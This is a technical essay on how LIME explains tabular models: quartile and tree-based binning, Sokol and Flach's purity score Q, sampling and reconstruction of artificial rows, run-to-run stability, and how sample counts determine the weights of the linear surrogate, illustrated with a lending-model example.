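Suppose the lending model's prediction jumps from 0.2 to 0.5 at an income of 30 thousand, and 10% of applicants earn less than that. The lowest quartile bin holds 25% of applicants, so 40% of the people in it are below the jump and 60% are above. The variance of the prediction inside the bin is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3² = 0.0216. A bin boundary at the 10th percentile would have removed this variance.

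The outer bins can also be very wide. The top quarter of incomes might run from 60 thousand to several million, and an explanation based on "income above 60 thousand" doesn't distinguish between them. Sokol and Flach suggest using only ranges with limits on both sides, so that a few extreme rows can't distort the explanation.

The roadmap in LIME's repository includes finding better alternatives to binning for tables. The maintainers describe binned features as definitely more interpretable, but suggest that treating the features as continuous might be better.

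### Boundaries from the predictions

The other option is to put bin boundaries where the predictions change. Sokol and Flach call this class-aware discretisation, as opposed to distribution-aware methods like quartiles. Either kind can use the whole table or only the rows near the one being explained. For local explanations, Sokol and Flach prefer class-aware bins built from nearby rows.

They measure success by how uniform the predictions are inside each cell. For predicted classes, they use the Gini impurity. If p_c is the share of the cell's rows that belong to class c, the impurity is

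L_G = Σ p_c (1 − p_c).

A cell with eight approvals and two refusals scores 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A cell with only one class scores 0, and the maximum with two classes is 0.5, when they are evenly split. The score is also the probability that two rows drawn at random from the cell, with replacement, belong to different classes.

For numerical predictions, including probabilities, they use the mean squared error around the cell's average, which is the variance:

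L_MSE = (1/n_i) Σ (y − ȳ_i)²,

where n_i is the number of rows in cell i, y is the prediction for a row and ȳ_i is the cell's average. The score for the whole representation is the average over cells, with each cell weighted by its number of rows:

Q = Σ n_i L_i / Σ n_i.

Lower values of Q are better. With L_MSE, Q is the average variance within cells. With two classes coded as 0 and 1, the Gini impurity of a cell is twice its variance, so the two versions of Q rank representations in the same order.

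Gini impurity and squared error can disagree when the black box returns probabilities. Suppose a cell contains two rows with approval probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99. Both count as approvals, so the Gini impurity is zero. But LIME fits its surrogate to the probabilities, and the surrogate has to return the same number for both rows, so the squared error is above zero. Squared error is therefore the more relevant score for LIME.

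Q also has to be read together with the number of cells. Splitting a cell never raises Q, so giving every row its own cell produces a perfect score of zero.

#### How a decision tree chooses the boundaries

A decision tree suits this job because its standard training procedure is designed to reduce the same kind of score. The procedure compares every possible cut in every column, makes the one that lowers the impurity most, and then repeats this within each part. The final parts, called leaves, are boxes like those made by binning, but they do not have to form a grid.

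In the lending example, all nine rows together have a Q of 0.06. Splitting income at either 30 or 60 thousand lowers Q to 0.015, while splitting debt leaves it at 0.06. The procedure splits income at one threshold and then the other, which brings Q to zero with three leaves. The original grid needed nine boxes to reach zero, and the four yes-or-no codes never reached it.

Because the procedure makes one cut at a time, it can miss patterns that involve two columns. In the previous section's example, a model favoured applicants who had a job or a mortgage but not both. Cutting on either column leaves an average of 0.5 on each side. A procedure that requires every cut to reduce the impurity would stop immediately, even though two levels of cuts would separate the predictions perfectly. Sokol and Flach acknowledge that tree training is usually greedy in this way, and suggest that methods that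 consider several columns at once could do better.

#### Older methods that bin one column at a time

Data analysts used a target to choose bins long before anyone used bins to explain black boxes. scikit-mine's *Preprocessing*, the documentation of a Python library for data mining, describes a well-known method by Fayyad and Irani that uses the class of each row to choose intervals that minimise entropy. Entropy, like the Gini impurity, measures how mixed the classes are, and is zero when all rows in an interval have the same class.

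The documentation of Feature-engine, a library for preparing data, traces a related technique to Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues' entry in the 2009 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition. They trained a separate small decision tree on each column, with at most two, three or four levels of cuts, and added the tree's predictions to the table as a new column. They reported that this significantly improved their linear models.

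That technique avoids the merging problem because it replaces each bin with a number instead of a yes or no. In the lending example, income would become 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 depending on the bin, and a linear surrogate could then reproduce the model exactly. But the new feature, "the average prediction for people in this income range", would be harder for the reader to grasp than the range itself.

All methods that bin each column separately have the same limitation as the greedy tree. In the job-or-mortgage example, neither column alone gives any information about the prediction, so a method that processes one column at a time has no basis for placing a boundary.

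### Quartiles against trees on four datasets

Sokol and Flach compared the two kinds of boundary on four public datasets. They scored the two classification problems, wine recognition and breast cancer diagnosis, with Gini impurity, and the two regression problems, Boston house prices and diabetes progression, with squared error.

They measured Q for quartiles after discretisation and again after binarisation. For trees, they measured Q in the leaves and varied the number of leaves. Each approach had a global version, based on the whole dataset, and a local version, based on the neighbourhood of a single row. The neighbourhood contained all rows whose distance from that row was at most 30% of the largest distance between any two rows.

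The trees needed fewer codes than the quartiles to reach the same purity. For the two regression datasets, Sokol and Flach report how many leaves a tree needed to beat quartile discretisation before binarisation merged any boxes.

| Dataset | Version | Leaves the tree needed | Boxes in use with quartiles | Leaves as a share of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | Global | 80 | 441 | 18% |
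| Boston housing | Local | 64 | 337 | 19% |
| Diabetes | Global | 224 | 428 | 52% |
| Diabetes | Local | 112 | 245 | 46% |

The trees needed about a fifth as many cells for house prices and about half as many for diabetes. The comparison also favoured the quartile bins, since they can only get less pure when binarisation merges them.

#### Almost every row had a box to itself

The numbers of boxes look less impressive next to the size of the datasets. If the 442 rows of the diabetes data occupy 428 boxes, at least 414 rows must be alone in their boxes. In the Boston data, at least 376 of the 506 rows must be alone.

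A box with a single row has a variance of zero, whatever the label is. The quartile scores therefore say little about whether the bins suit the data. One way to see this is to imagine shuffling the labels at random among the rows, so that they have no connection with the columns. If n rows occupy K boxes, the average value of Q over all shuffles, as a share of the variance of the labels, is

(n − K)/(n − 1).

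This is 14/441, or about 3%, for diabetes and 65/505, or about 13%, for Boston. Quartile bins would therefore appear to capture 97% of the variation in the diabetes labels even if the labels were pure noise.

The trees have the same problem, since a tree with 224 leaves averages fewer than two diabetes rows per leaf. Trees also have an advantage over the quartiles, because training uses the labels and can isolate unusual rows. The Boston result is more convincing. With 80 leaves for 506 rows, the average leaf has more than six rows, so a good score is less likely to be an accident.

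#### What the trees were scored on

Sokol and Flach fitted each global tree to the whole dataset and measured its purity on that dataset and on neighbourhoods drawn from it. They fitted each local tree to one neighbourhood and measured its purity on the same neighbourhood. Training also minimises almost exactly what Q measures. They say they chose trees because of this similarity, but it means the trees were bound to do well. The experiment measures the size of the trees' advantage on these rows but doesn't test whether it would hold for new ones.

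The 2020 version of the experiment was a less even comparison. It used neighbourhoods of 60% of the largest distance, and compared local trees with quartile bins computed from the whole dataset. The local trees seem to have had the advantage, because they were fitted only to the rows on which they would be scored, although Sokol and Flach described them as "disadvantaged" because they had access to less data. The 2024 version added local quartiles, which also adapt to the neighbourhood, but not to its labels.

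A neighbourhood based on the largest distance is also sensitive to outliers, because one extreme row can increase that distance and so enlarge every neighbourhood. An isolated row may have few neighbours or none, and then any representation will score near zero.

#### True labels in place of a black box

In their experiment, Sokol and Flach used the true labels from the datasets instead of a black box's predictions, and claimed that this "does not affect the validity of our experiments in any way". That claim is hard to accept for experiments about faithfulness to a model.

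A black box whose output depends only on a patient's record gives the same prediction to two patients with identical records, but their diabetes can progress differently because the records leave things out. A tree fitted to the true labels may use many of its leaves to fit such differences. A tree explaining a smooth model of the same data might need far fewer leaves, and one explaining a very irregular model might need more, so the counts of 80 and 224 do not carry over to explanations of either model.

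Labels also exist only for the rows in the dataset, whereas an explainer can query a black box on any row. With a real model, one could fit the boundaries to one set of queries and then measure Q on thousands of new rows inside the same cells. This would address both the single-row boxes and the scoring on training data, with little extra work.

#### Counting codes is not the same as measuring simplicity

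The comparison treats a representation with fewer codes as simpler, which is only partly true for a reader. LIME's list makes one statement per column, such as "income between 30 and 60 thousand". A tree's leaf corresponds to a chain of conditions, and the longest chain has at least seven conditions in a tree with 80 leaves and at least eight in a tree with 224.

The conditions in a chain also apply together. A reader learns that the explained row belongs to a certain region, but doesn't get separate answers for income and debt unless the explainer does more, such as presenting the tree itself as the surrogate.

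### How new is prediction-aware binning?

In both versions of their paper, Sokol and Flach state that, to the best of their knowledge, class-aware discretisation is absent from the explainability literature. They overlook an option in LIME, the software they criticise. According to its documentation, "entropy" is an alternative to quartiles and deciles, and the discretiser may use the training labels. The documentation doesn't describe the calculation, but the name and the use of labels suggest a method similar to Fayyad and Irani's.

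LIME's option still falls short of what Sokol and Flach want. It takes training labels, so its boundaries reflect the black box only if the user supplies the model's predictions instead. It returns a separate list of boundaries for each column, so it can't form regions that depend on income and debt together. It also normally works on the whole training set. However, Sokol and Flach's own experiment also uses true labels, so in that respect it is no closer to a black box than LIME's option.

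Users can also write their own discretiser for LIME, which receives the data and labels and must return the boundaries for each column. A user who wanted prediction-aware bins near one row could therefore create a new explainer for that row, with nearby rows as the training data and the model's predictions as the labels.

Local bins also have a precedent. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, Staniak and Biecek's R package localModel computes bins separately for each explained row. This alone does not make localModel a counterexample to the claim, because bins can be local without depending on the predictions.

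A closer example is RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008 and Sokol and Flach discuss. It trains a random forest, extracts rules from the trees and uses them as yes-or-no features in a linear model. Because the forest is trained to predict the target, the boundaries in the rules depend on the target too. Unlike bins, the rules overlap, so one row can satisfy many of them.

The broad claim of absence is therefore too strong. Sokol and Flach's more lasting contribution is the idea that one can score the representation separately from the surrogate, and their proposal of Q to do so.

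### Keeping more than a yes or a no

The boundaries in the lending example were already perfect, so adjusting them cannot repair the loss. Repairing it requires either changing what "no" means or asking more than one question about a column.

Sokol and Flach suggest grouping bins by what they have in common rather than by their position relative to the explained row. A feature can then cover ranges that are not next to each other. For the blood pressure model, "very low or very high" would be a single feature that is faithful for every patient, including those outside the healthy range.

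They also suggest narrowing the alternative, so the explainer could compare an income between 30 and 60 thousand only with one between 60 and 90 thousand. In the lending example, this gives a clear answer, a difference of 0.3 in the probability of approval. But it leaves out lower incomes, so a full account would need a second comparison.

Another way is to ask one question for each boundary. For the lending model, these would be "is the income at least 30 thousand?" and "is it at least 60 thousand?" If z_1 and z_2 are the answers, the linear surrogate

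g = 0.2 + 0.3 z_1 + 0.3 z_2

matches the black box for all nine rows. It also shows the middle-income applicant that having passed the first threshold helped, and that passing the second would help again. In general, p bins require p − 1 questions per column, and together the answers identify the bin, so nothing is lost after discretisation. The price is a longer explanation. With LIME's four bins and ten columns, the reader would have 30 weights to look at, where the default gives ten.

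## Turning yes-or-no features back into rows of data

A surrogate can work with yes-or-no answers, but a black box such as a lending model that expects an income and a debt cannot process a "no" to "income between 30 and 60 thousand". Sokol and Flach note that text mostly avoids this problem, because text classifiers do not need inputs of a fixed size. Models for tables usually need a value in every column. Some accept blanks, but a blank can carry information, for example if applicants without a job tend to leave the income box empty.

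An explainer therefore has to make up an income for every "no" by choosing one of the other bins and then a number inside it. This step from a code back to a full row is called reconstruction.

### How LIME makes up a row

Accounts of LIME differ on where the sampling starts. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the general method as changing randomly chosen 1s to 0s in the explained row's binary code, which is roughly what LIME does for text and images. For tables, Sokol and colleagues write in their main text as if LIME sampled codes and then turned them back into rows, but in their appendix's step-by-step account they describe LIME as sampling bins.

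The appendix is right. By default, the software replaces each number with its bin and then handles the column as if it were categorical. For categorical columns, LIME's documentation describes drawing values according to the training distribution and recording a 1 when the value matches the explained row's. One artificial row comes about like this:

1. For each column, LIME draws a bin at random. Bins that are more common in the training data are more likely.
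2. It compares each bin with the explained row's bin and records a 1 or a 0.
3. For each numerical column, it draws a number inside the chosen bin.
4. It sends the numbers to the black box and stores the prediction next to the ones and zeros.

LIME starts with a bin and derives both the code and the number from it, so it never inverts the code.

Descriptions of step 3 vary too. Sokol and Flach mention only a "random allocation" of the value to one of the ranges. Sokol and colleagues describe a normal distribution fitted to each bin, with clipping at the boundaries. LIME's code uses a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation of the bin's training values, cut off at the bin's edges. Strict clipping would instead move draws outside the bin to the nearest edge, so rows would pile up there. The draw is not uniform, since values near the bin's average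 are usually more likely. In the outer bins, the cut-offs are the smallest and largest training values, so "income above 60 thousand" never produces an income higher than any in the training data.

The documentation adds to the confusion by describing numerical features as sampled from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole column, which is true only when the user turns binning off.

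The code can also return the wrong value for columns where more than a quarter of the rows share the lowest value. The lowest bin then contains only that value, so LIME skips the draw but returns the value on a standardised scale, where it is zero. This is harmless for debts of zero, but if the lowest value is 1, the black box receives a 0 that may not occur anywhere in the data.

In the lending example, three of the artificial rows might look like this.

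| Income bin drawn | Debt bin drawn | Income matches? | Debt matches? | Income sent to the model | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 thousand | Middle | No | Yes | 22,400 | 0.2 |
| 60 thousand and above | Middle | No | Yes | 81,900 | 0.8 |
| 30 to 60 thousand | High | Yes | No | 37,600 | 0.5 |

If low and high incomes are equally common, switching income "off" gives 0.2 or 0.8 at random, averaging 0.5. Leaving it "on" also gives 0.5.

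As the third row shows, a 1 for income keeps only the bin, and LIME draws a new income from that bin. This differs from text and images, where a 1 keeps the original word or segment exactly. The values of the row being explained enter the sample only once, as the sample's first row.

### Noise that shrinks as the sample grows

Leaving aside the closeness weights and the ridge penalty, LIME's weight for income in this example is approximately the average prediction over the "yes" rows minus the average over the "no" rows. Every "yes" gives exactly 0.5. Every "no" gives a value 0.3 above or below that. With n artificial rows and equally common bins, about 2n/3 rows have a "no", so the weight varies between runs with a standard deviation of

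0.3 / √(2n/3).

| Artificial rows | Typical size of the income weight |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.037 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 |
| 500,000 | 0.0005 |

The sign of this weight varies randomly between runs, so a middle income may appear to have helped the applicant slightly in one run and hurt in the next.

This sampling noise falls with the square root of the number of rows, so halving it takes four times as many queries. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the weights converge to fixed values as the sample grows. Here that value is the zero calculated earlier, so a larger sample only makes the misleading explanation more stable.

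### How much explanations change between runs

Patel (2026) reports in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that Zhang and colleagues (2019) attributed the uncertainty in LIME's explanations to randomness in its sampling and to variation across explained rows. Sokol and colleagues believed that the root cause for tables was the random draw of a value inside each bin, and that the earlier work had missed it. This draw adds noise, but it cannot be the only source. LIME for images has no such draw, because painting over a given segment with its average colour always produces the same picture. Its explanations can still change from run to run, because each run paints over different combinations of segments.

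To measure such changes, researchers repeat the explanation of one row and compare the results. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which applies LIME to images of documents, uses the average agreement between pairs of runs:

consistency = 2/(R(R − 1)) × Σ ρ(w⁽ᵃ⁾, w⁽ᵇ⁾), summed over all pairs of runs a < b.

R is the number of runs, w⁽ᵃ⁾ is the list of weights from run a, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. ρ is 1 when two runs rank the features identically and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

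A rank correlation can make the noise look worse than it is. In the lending example, the weights of income and debt both converge to zero as LIME draws more rows, so their order stays random even when the weights are negligible. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measures stability by how well repeated runs separate the weights of different features. The scores for LIME changed little with the number of runs, though five runs seemed to overestimate the separation on one dataset.

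Visani and colleagues proposed two indices that many later papers cite. Their Variable Stability Index compares which features appear in repeated explanations, and a companion index compares the features' weights.

Patel provides the clearest recent numbers on how much LIME explanations of tabular data vary between runs. He trained a random forest on American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then ran LIME five times with different random numbers for each of 120 people. Each explanation used 5,000 artificial rows and covered all 12 columns. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944. Swapping four pairs of neighbours in a ranking of 12 features, and one more pair two places apart, would give the same correlation. The three most important features were typically the same in both runs.

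Patel had turned off LIME's binning, so LIME did not draw values from within bins in these runs. This is further evidence that reconstruction is only part of the cause. It also means that the 0.944 figure does not apply to LIME's default settings.

KernelSHAP, a sampling method for estimating Shapley values, reached 0.997 on the same people. Age's share of the total weight varied about five times as much between runs of LIME as between runs of KernelSHAP. Patel acknowledges that the two methods did not evaluate the same number of rows. KernelSHAP evaluated 1,500 combinations of features on 40 background rows each, for a total of 60,000 rows, while LIME evaluated 5,000. Noise falls with the square root of the number of rows, so twelve times as many rows would cut LIME's noise by a factor of about 3.5. Most of the gap could therefore come from the difference in the number of rows.

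Stability also depends on the black box. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) applied the Variable Stability Index to models that predict the outcome of a business process from its steps so far. For each explainer, it correlated the stability scores for a neural network with those for XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees. The correlation was about 0.43 for LIME and 0.88 for AC4PM, a causal explainer. LIME's stability fell as the processes got longer with the neural network (a correlation of −0.66), but was only weakly related to length with XGBoost (−0.16). A decline is unsurprising because longer processes give LIME more to vary with each sample.

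Stability scores from different papers are hard to compare because the term "stability" covers several things. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) uses it for changes caused by repeated runs, slightly different input data, or a different model.

A surrogate that is too simple can also easily achieve high stability. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compared surrogates on eight datasets and described linear ones as very stable but "overly simplistic". More expressive surrogates fitted the black box better but could vary more between runs.

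### Averages that more rows cannot repair

Suppose the lending model has one extra step and predicts 0.7 for incomes from 55 to 60 thousand. An applicant who earns 58 thousand gets 0.7. LIME, however, fills its "yes" rows with incomes from the whole bin between 30 and 60 thousand. If one in six of them is above 55 thousand, their average prediction is

(5/6) × 0.5 + (1/6) × 0.7 ≈ 0.53.

The explanation then starts from a typical prediction of 0.53 for people "like" this applicant, whose own prediction is 0.7. Drawing more rows only makes that estimate more precise.

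The average also depends on the bell curve that LIME fits to the bin. In a bin from 0 to 30 thousand, for example, half the people might earn 5 thousand and half 25 thousand. The mean is then 15 thousand and the standard deviation is 10 thousand, so the curve peaks at 15 thousand. About 44% of LIME's draws fall between 10 and 20 thousand, although the data has no incomes in that range. If the model behaves oddly there, the odd outputs make up almost half of those averaged for the bin.

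Patel's experiment gives a rough upper limit on how much this averaging loses. In an extra set of runs with LIME's default binning on, the surrogate reproduced a median of 62% of the variation in the black box's predictions (R² = 0.62). The other 38% includes both the variation inside cells, which no surrogate on these features could capture, and the misfit of the linear model, but Patel doesn't separate the two.

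The median R² was lower with binning off, at 0.545, and Patel interprets this as a better local fit for binned features. But LIME draws its rows differently in the two settings, so the surrogates were fitted to the black box's outputs on different rows. The comparison therefore does not establish that binning preserves more of the model's behaviour.

### Applicants who could not exist

LIME draws each column independently of the others. It can therefore combine an age of 19 with 30 years of work experience.

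Such combinations can easily make up most of the sample. Suppose two columns always fall in the same quartile as each other. Real rows then use only 4 of the 16 combinations of bins, but LIME draws all 16 equally often, so three quarters of its rows are unlike any real one. With three such columns, the share rises to 15 in 16.

If the user has already split a category such as occupation into one-hot columns, LIME changes these columns independently and, as Patel points out, produces people with two occupations or none. With 15 equally common occupations, each artificial person has exactly one with probability (14/15)^14, or about 38%. Users can avoid this by giving LIME the occupation as a single column and declaring it categorical, as Patel did. LIME then draws one occupation for each person, but still independently of the person's age or education.

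The black box must return a prediction even for an impossible row, but its training did not determine what that prediction should be. Suppose the lender has never had an applicant with both a low income and high debt, and the model happens to return 0.9 for that combination instead of 0.2. Predictions for real applicants stay the same. For the middle-income, middle-debt applicant, however, the average over the "no" rows rises from 0.5 to about 0.62 for both income and debt. The surrogate now gives each of the two features a weight of about −0.12. According to the explanation, middle debt counted against the applicant as much as middle income did, although debt makes no difference to any real person's prediction.

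*Regional Explanations* (2026) also identifies sampling that ignores the dependence between features as a cause of inconsistent explanations. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues in which someone deliberately exploits this problem with a model that discriminates against real people but gives unbiased predictions on unrealistic rows. Because many of the explainer's queries use unrealistic rows, LIME and SHAP can both produce harmless-looking explanations of a biased model.

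It is less clear how often the problem distorts explanations in practice. Patel treats unrealistic rows as a limitation of his study and does not measure their effect. LIME's maintainers plan to improve sampling for tables, possibly with some form of conditional sampling.

### Sampling rows first and simplifying them afterwards

For tables, Sokol and colleagues propose that the explainer first draw full rows in the original columns and query the black box with them. It then computes each row's yes-or-no answers and stores them with the row, as in the lookup table described earlier, so it never has to reconstruct a row from them.

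The advantage of the new order is that an explainer can take its rows from a better source. The order does not reduce the noise by itself. If an explainer drew full rows at the same frequencies that LIME's bins and bell curves produce, it would get the same mix of codes, rows and predictions as LIME.

One such source is the training data. ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, samples general data by kernel density estimation. This usually means picking a training row at random and adding a little noise. If the estimate covers all columns together, the artificial rows stay close to combinations that occur in the training data.

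The explainer may lose locality if it samples in the original columns. When it samples yes-or-no answers instead, every artificial row is the explained row with some answers changed. Sokol and colleagues therefore consider almost any sampling method good enough for the yes-or-no features, but ask for a local one in the original columns.

LIME's default sample is less local than this suggests. With quartile bins, each answer has about a 1/4 chance of being "yes". In a table with ten independent columns, an artificial row matches the explained one in 2.5 columns on average, and only about 2 rows in 5,000 match in eight or more. The closeness weights do little to change this. At LIME's default setting, a row with k "no" answers in d columns has the weight exp(−k/(1.125d)), so even a row that differs in every column counts 41% as much as the explained row.

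Turning off LIME's binning does not make the sample local either. According to the documentation, LIME then draws values from a normal distribution centred on each column's mean, unless the user switches on the option "sample_around_instance". Sokol and colleagues instead describe the draws as centred on the explained row, with a spread taken from the whole dataset.

#### The size of the neighbourhood changes the answer

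If a local sampler stays too close to the explained row, nearly every answer is "yes", and the surrogate is fitted with almost no "no" answers for comparison. For an applicant who earns 45 thousand, draws from a normal distribution centered on that income with a standard deviation of 5 thousand fall outside the bin between 30 and 60 thousand only 0.27% of the time, or about 13 times in 5,000.

If the sampler reaches further, the meaning of "no" depends on where in the bin the applicant is. With the same standard deviation, an applicant on 58 thousand almost never gets an artificial income below 30 thousand, so "no" almost always means an income above 60 thousand and a prediction of 0.8. The middle bin's weight is then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. For an applicant on 32 thousand, "no" almost always means an income below 30 thousand, and the weight is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. The two explanations would give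 the feature "income between 30 and 60 thousand" opposite weights, although the original lending model gives both applicants a probability of 0.5.

Both weights are informative, because each compares the applicant with the nearest people whom the model treats differently. But a reader needs to know how large the neighbourhood was. If the standard deviation grows to 30 thousand, the comparison for the applicant on 58 thousand starts to include low incomes, and the weight shrinks to about −0.14. ELI5's documentation warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can even produce opposite explanations.

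#### A comparison of samplers on the iris data

The sampler must also find rows with different predictions, since a surrogate cannot learn anything if every row gets the same prediction. Sokol and colleagues mention as candidates MixUp, which creates new rows as weighted averages of existing ones, and Growing Spheres, which searches in widening rings around the explained row until the prediction changes.

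In an appendix, they compare several samplers on the iris dataset, which contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species. The black box was a random forest. Each sampler generated 150 points around one chosen flower, and the plots show these points by sepal length and width, coloured by predicted species. Some samplers had trouble reaching the nearest boundary between species when the flower was far from it. The samples also contained many more points from some species than from others, which the surrogate's training has to account for.

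This shows that the choice of sampler matters, but not which sampler is best. The comparison is visual, without a score, and covers one flower in a two-dimensional view. Sokol and colleagues expect the difficulty to be common in tables with many columns, where the plots would not help. Laugel and colleagues tested a local sampler against LIME, but with LIME's binning turned off, so their result may not apply to the default method.

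Even a perfect sampler leaves the map φ as it was, so the variance inside cells still limits how well any surrogate can do.

### What a fixed random seed does

A random seed is a starting number that makes a computer's random draws repeatable. Sokol and colleagues argue that explanations based on random sampling are reproducible only if the seed is fixed. LIME users can fix it with the "random_state" option.

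Setting the seed once is not enough to make a repeated explanation match the first. LIME's explainer starts a sequence of random numbers when the user creates it and continues that sequence with every explanation, so a repeated explanation uses new random draws. Patel reset the seed for each explanation so that the result did not depend on the order in which he processed the rows.

Fixing the random seed makes the noise repeatable but not smaller. In the lending example, one seed could give a middle income a weight of +0.005 every time, although another would give −0.005. A lender could also try several seeds and keep the explanation it liked best. Fixing the seed doesn't change what LIME averages over in each bin, or how likely its rows are to describe people who couldn't exist.

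Shared seeds are more useful for comparing two versions of a model or its data. Patel sorted ages into ten equal-width bins, replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin before the model received it, and reran LIME with the same seeds. The weight of age typically moved by 0.0001. When he changed only the seed, it moved by 0.0023. Had the two versions used different seeds, the effect of binning would have been too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds. Patel therefore recommends that anyone who reports a change in explanations also report how much they move when only the seed changes.

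## What the weights of a linear surrogate measure

After sampling, an explainer has a fixed set of rows, each with its yes-or-no answers and the black box's prediction, and only has to fit the linear surrogate. With two features, a short formula gives the surrogate's weights from these rows. Sokol and Flach derived it for ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, which picks the weights that minimize the total squared error. They left out LIME's ridge penalty and closeness weights, but adding the closeness weights would only have the same effect as changing the number of rows with each pair of answers.

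### From rows to three equations

In the lending example, the two features are whether a row is in the same income bin as the explained applicant and whether it is in the same debt bin. Sokol and Flach write w for the number of rows with each pair of feature values.

| Number of rows | Income in the same bin? | Debt in the same bin? | Value in the example | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
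| w_11 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| w_10 | Yes | No | 2 | 0.5 |
| w_01 | No | Yes | 2 | 0.5 |
| w_00 | No | No | 4 | 0.5 |

To keep the surrogate's weights apart from these counts, let the surrogate be

g(z) = β_0 + β_1 z_1 + β_2 z_2.

Here β_1 is the weight of income and β_2 is the weight of debt. The intercept β_0 is the surrogate's output for a row where both answers are no.

At the best fit, the surrogate's errors cancel out over all rows, over the rows with a "yes" for income, and over the rows with a "yes" for debt. If the surrogate were too low on average for the rows with a "yes" for income, raising β_1 slightly would reduce the total squared error, so the fit would not yet be the best one. Let n be the total number of rows and ȳ their average prediction. Let ȳ_I be the average prediction over the rows with a "yes" for income, and ȳ_D the average over those with a "yes" for debt. The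 three conditions are then

β_0 + β_1 (w_11 + w_10)/n + β_2 (w_11 + w_01)/n = ȳ

β_0 + β_1 + β_2 w_11/(w_11 + w_10) = ȳ_I

β_0 + β_1 w_11/(w_11 + w_01) + β_2 = ȳ_D.

Sokol and Flach write the same result as a single matrix equation, which has exactly one solution if at least three of the four pairs of answers occur in the sample. The weights depend on the sample only through the four counts, and on the black box only through the three averages.

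In the lending example, all three averages are 0.5 and all the fractions are 1/3. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (2/3)β_1 = 0, so β_1 = 0. Likewise, β_2 = 0, and the intercept is 0.5. A model that returned 0.5 for every applicant would get the same explanation, because both models give the same equations once binarisation has merged the low and high earners.

### The weight of income as an average of differences

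Solving the equations for β_1 gives a formula that is easier to interpret. It is a special case of a result that Angrist published in 1998 for estimating the effect of a treatment, and that Hazlett and Shinkre (2024) restate in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*. Write m_11, m_10, m_01 and m_00 for the average predictions in the four cells. Among the rows with a "yes" for debt, those in the applicant's income bin differ from the others by m_11 − m_01 on average. Among the rows with a "no" for debt, the difference is m_10 − m_00. The weight of income is an average of these two differences:

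β_1 = [v_1 (m_11 − m_01) + v_0 (m_10 − m_00)] / (v_1 + v_0),

with v_1 = w_11 w_01/(w_11 + w_01) and v_0 = w_10 w_00/(w_10 + w_00).

A debt group counts for more in the weight of income when it has many rows and when those rows split evenly between "yes" and "no" for income. A group whose rows all have the same income value does not count, because it has no rows with the other value to compare them with. The formula for the weight of debt is the same with the two features swapped.

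Hazlett and Shinkre point out that Angrist's version assumes the share of "yes" rows depends linearly on the other features. This is always true when there is only one other feature and it is yes-or-no, but it can fail with more features. It still holds if the explainer draws each column independently, because the share of "yes" rows is then the same everywhere, apart from sampling noise.

### Copies of the same rows change the sign

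Suppose the sample contains each of the three high-income rows twice. The extra rows are copies, so they add no information about the model. But the two cells with a "no" for income now contain two high earners for every low earner, and their average prediction rises from 0.5 to (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6. Both differences in the formula become 0.5 − 0.6, so the weight of income is −0.1. If the sample instead contains each low-income row twice, the average falls to 0.4 and the weight is +0.1. The weight of debt stays zero in both cases.

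More generally, let s be the share of high earners among the rows with a "no" for income, and suppose it is the same for all debts. Then

β_1 = 0.5 − [0.2(1 − s) + 0.8s] = 0.3 − 0.6s.

| High earners among the "no" rows | Average prediction for "no" | Weight of income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| One third | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two thirds | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| All | 0.8 | −0.3 |

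The applicant, the model and the bins are the same in every row of this table. A reader will think that a middle income helped if the weight is +0.1 and hurt if it is −0.1. Both are correct least-squares weights, and a larger sample with the same shares would give the same weights. The usual bar chart shows the weight but not the mix of sampled rows that produced it, so the reader can't know which weight to expect.

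LIME samples each bin as often as it occurs in LIME's training data, so the share of samples in each bin depends on who is in that data. If a lender gains wealthier customers and updates the data but keeps the same model and bin boundaries, the weight of a middle income will fall. An applicant could then get a different explanation of the same decision.

#### How the ignored column gets a weight

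The unused column can also get a nonzero weight if the extra rows are not spread evenly over the debts. Suppose the sample repeats only the row for the high earner with middle debt. The cell with "no" for income and "yes" for debt now averages 0.6, while the other three stay at 0.5. Debt, which the model ignores, then gets a weight of about +0.07, larger in size than income's weight of about −0.04.

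This happens because the description no longer records whether a "no" means a low or a high income. In this sample, middle debt is slightly more common among the high earners, so it provides some of the missing information, and the least-squares fit uses it. Drawing the columns independently, as LIME does, prevents this apart from sampling noise. An explainer that takes its rows from real data avoids impossible applicants but is prone to this problem, because income and debt are usually correlated in real data.

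#### Different bins, same explanation

Sokol and Flach treat the dependence on counts as a possible means of manipulation. They bin 24 evenly spaced rows in two ways, one that ignores the model's predictions and one that follows the border between its classes. The counts, in the order w_11, w_10, w_01, w_00, are 4, 4, 8 and 8 for the first binning and 2, 2, 10 and 10 for the second. Adding three rows to each of the two smaller cells changes the second set to 5, 5, 10 and 10, which has the same proportions as the first.

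If the added rows also make the average predictions match, the two explanations are identical, even though one set of bins is much more faithful. Sokol and Flach make this argument for a surrogate without an intercept. It also holds with an intercept, provided the average over all rows matches too, because all four proportions match. Sokol and Flach add that the averages are easier to match when the black box returns only a class, because then only the side of the border each new row falls on matters.

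The example also shows why good bins alone cannot guarantee a good explanation. An auditor who finds the bins faithful would still have to examine the sample.

### What happens without an intercept

Sokol and Flach also solve the equations for a surrogate with no intercept. The first equation disappears, β_0 disappears from the other two, and the lending example leaves

β_1 + β_2/3 = 0.5 and β_1/3 + β_2 = 0.5.

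The solution is β_1 = β_2 = 0.375. Income and debt get the same positive weight, although the model ignores debt.

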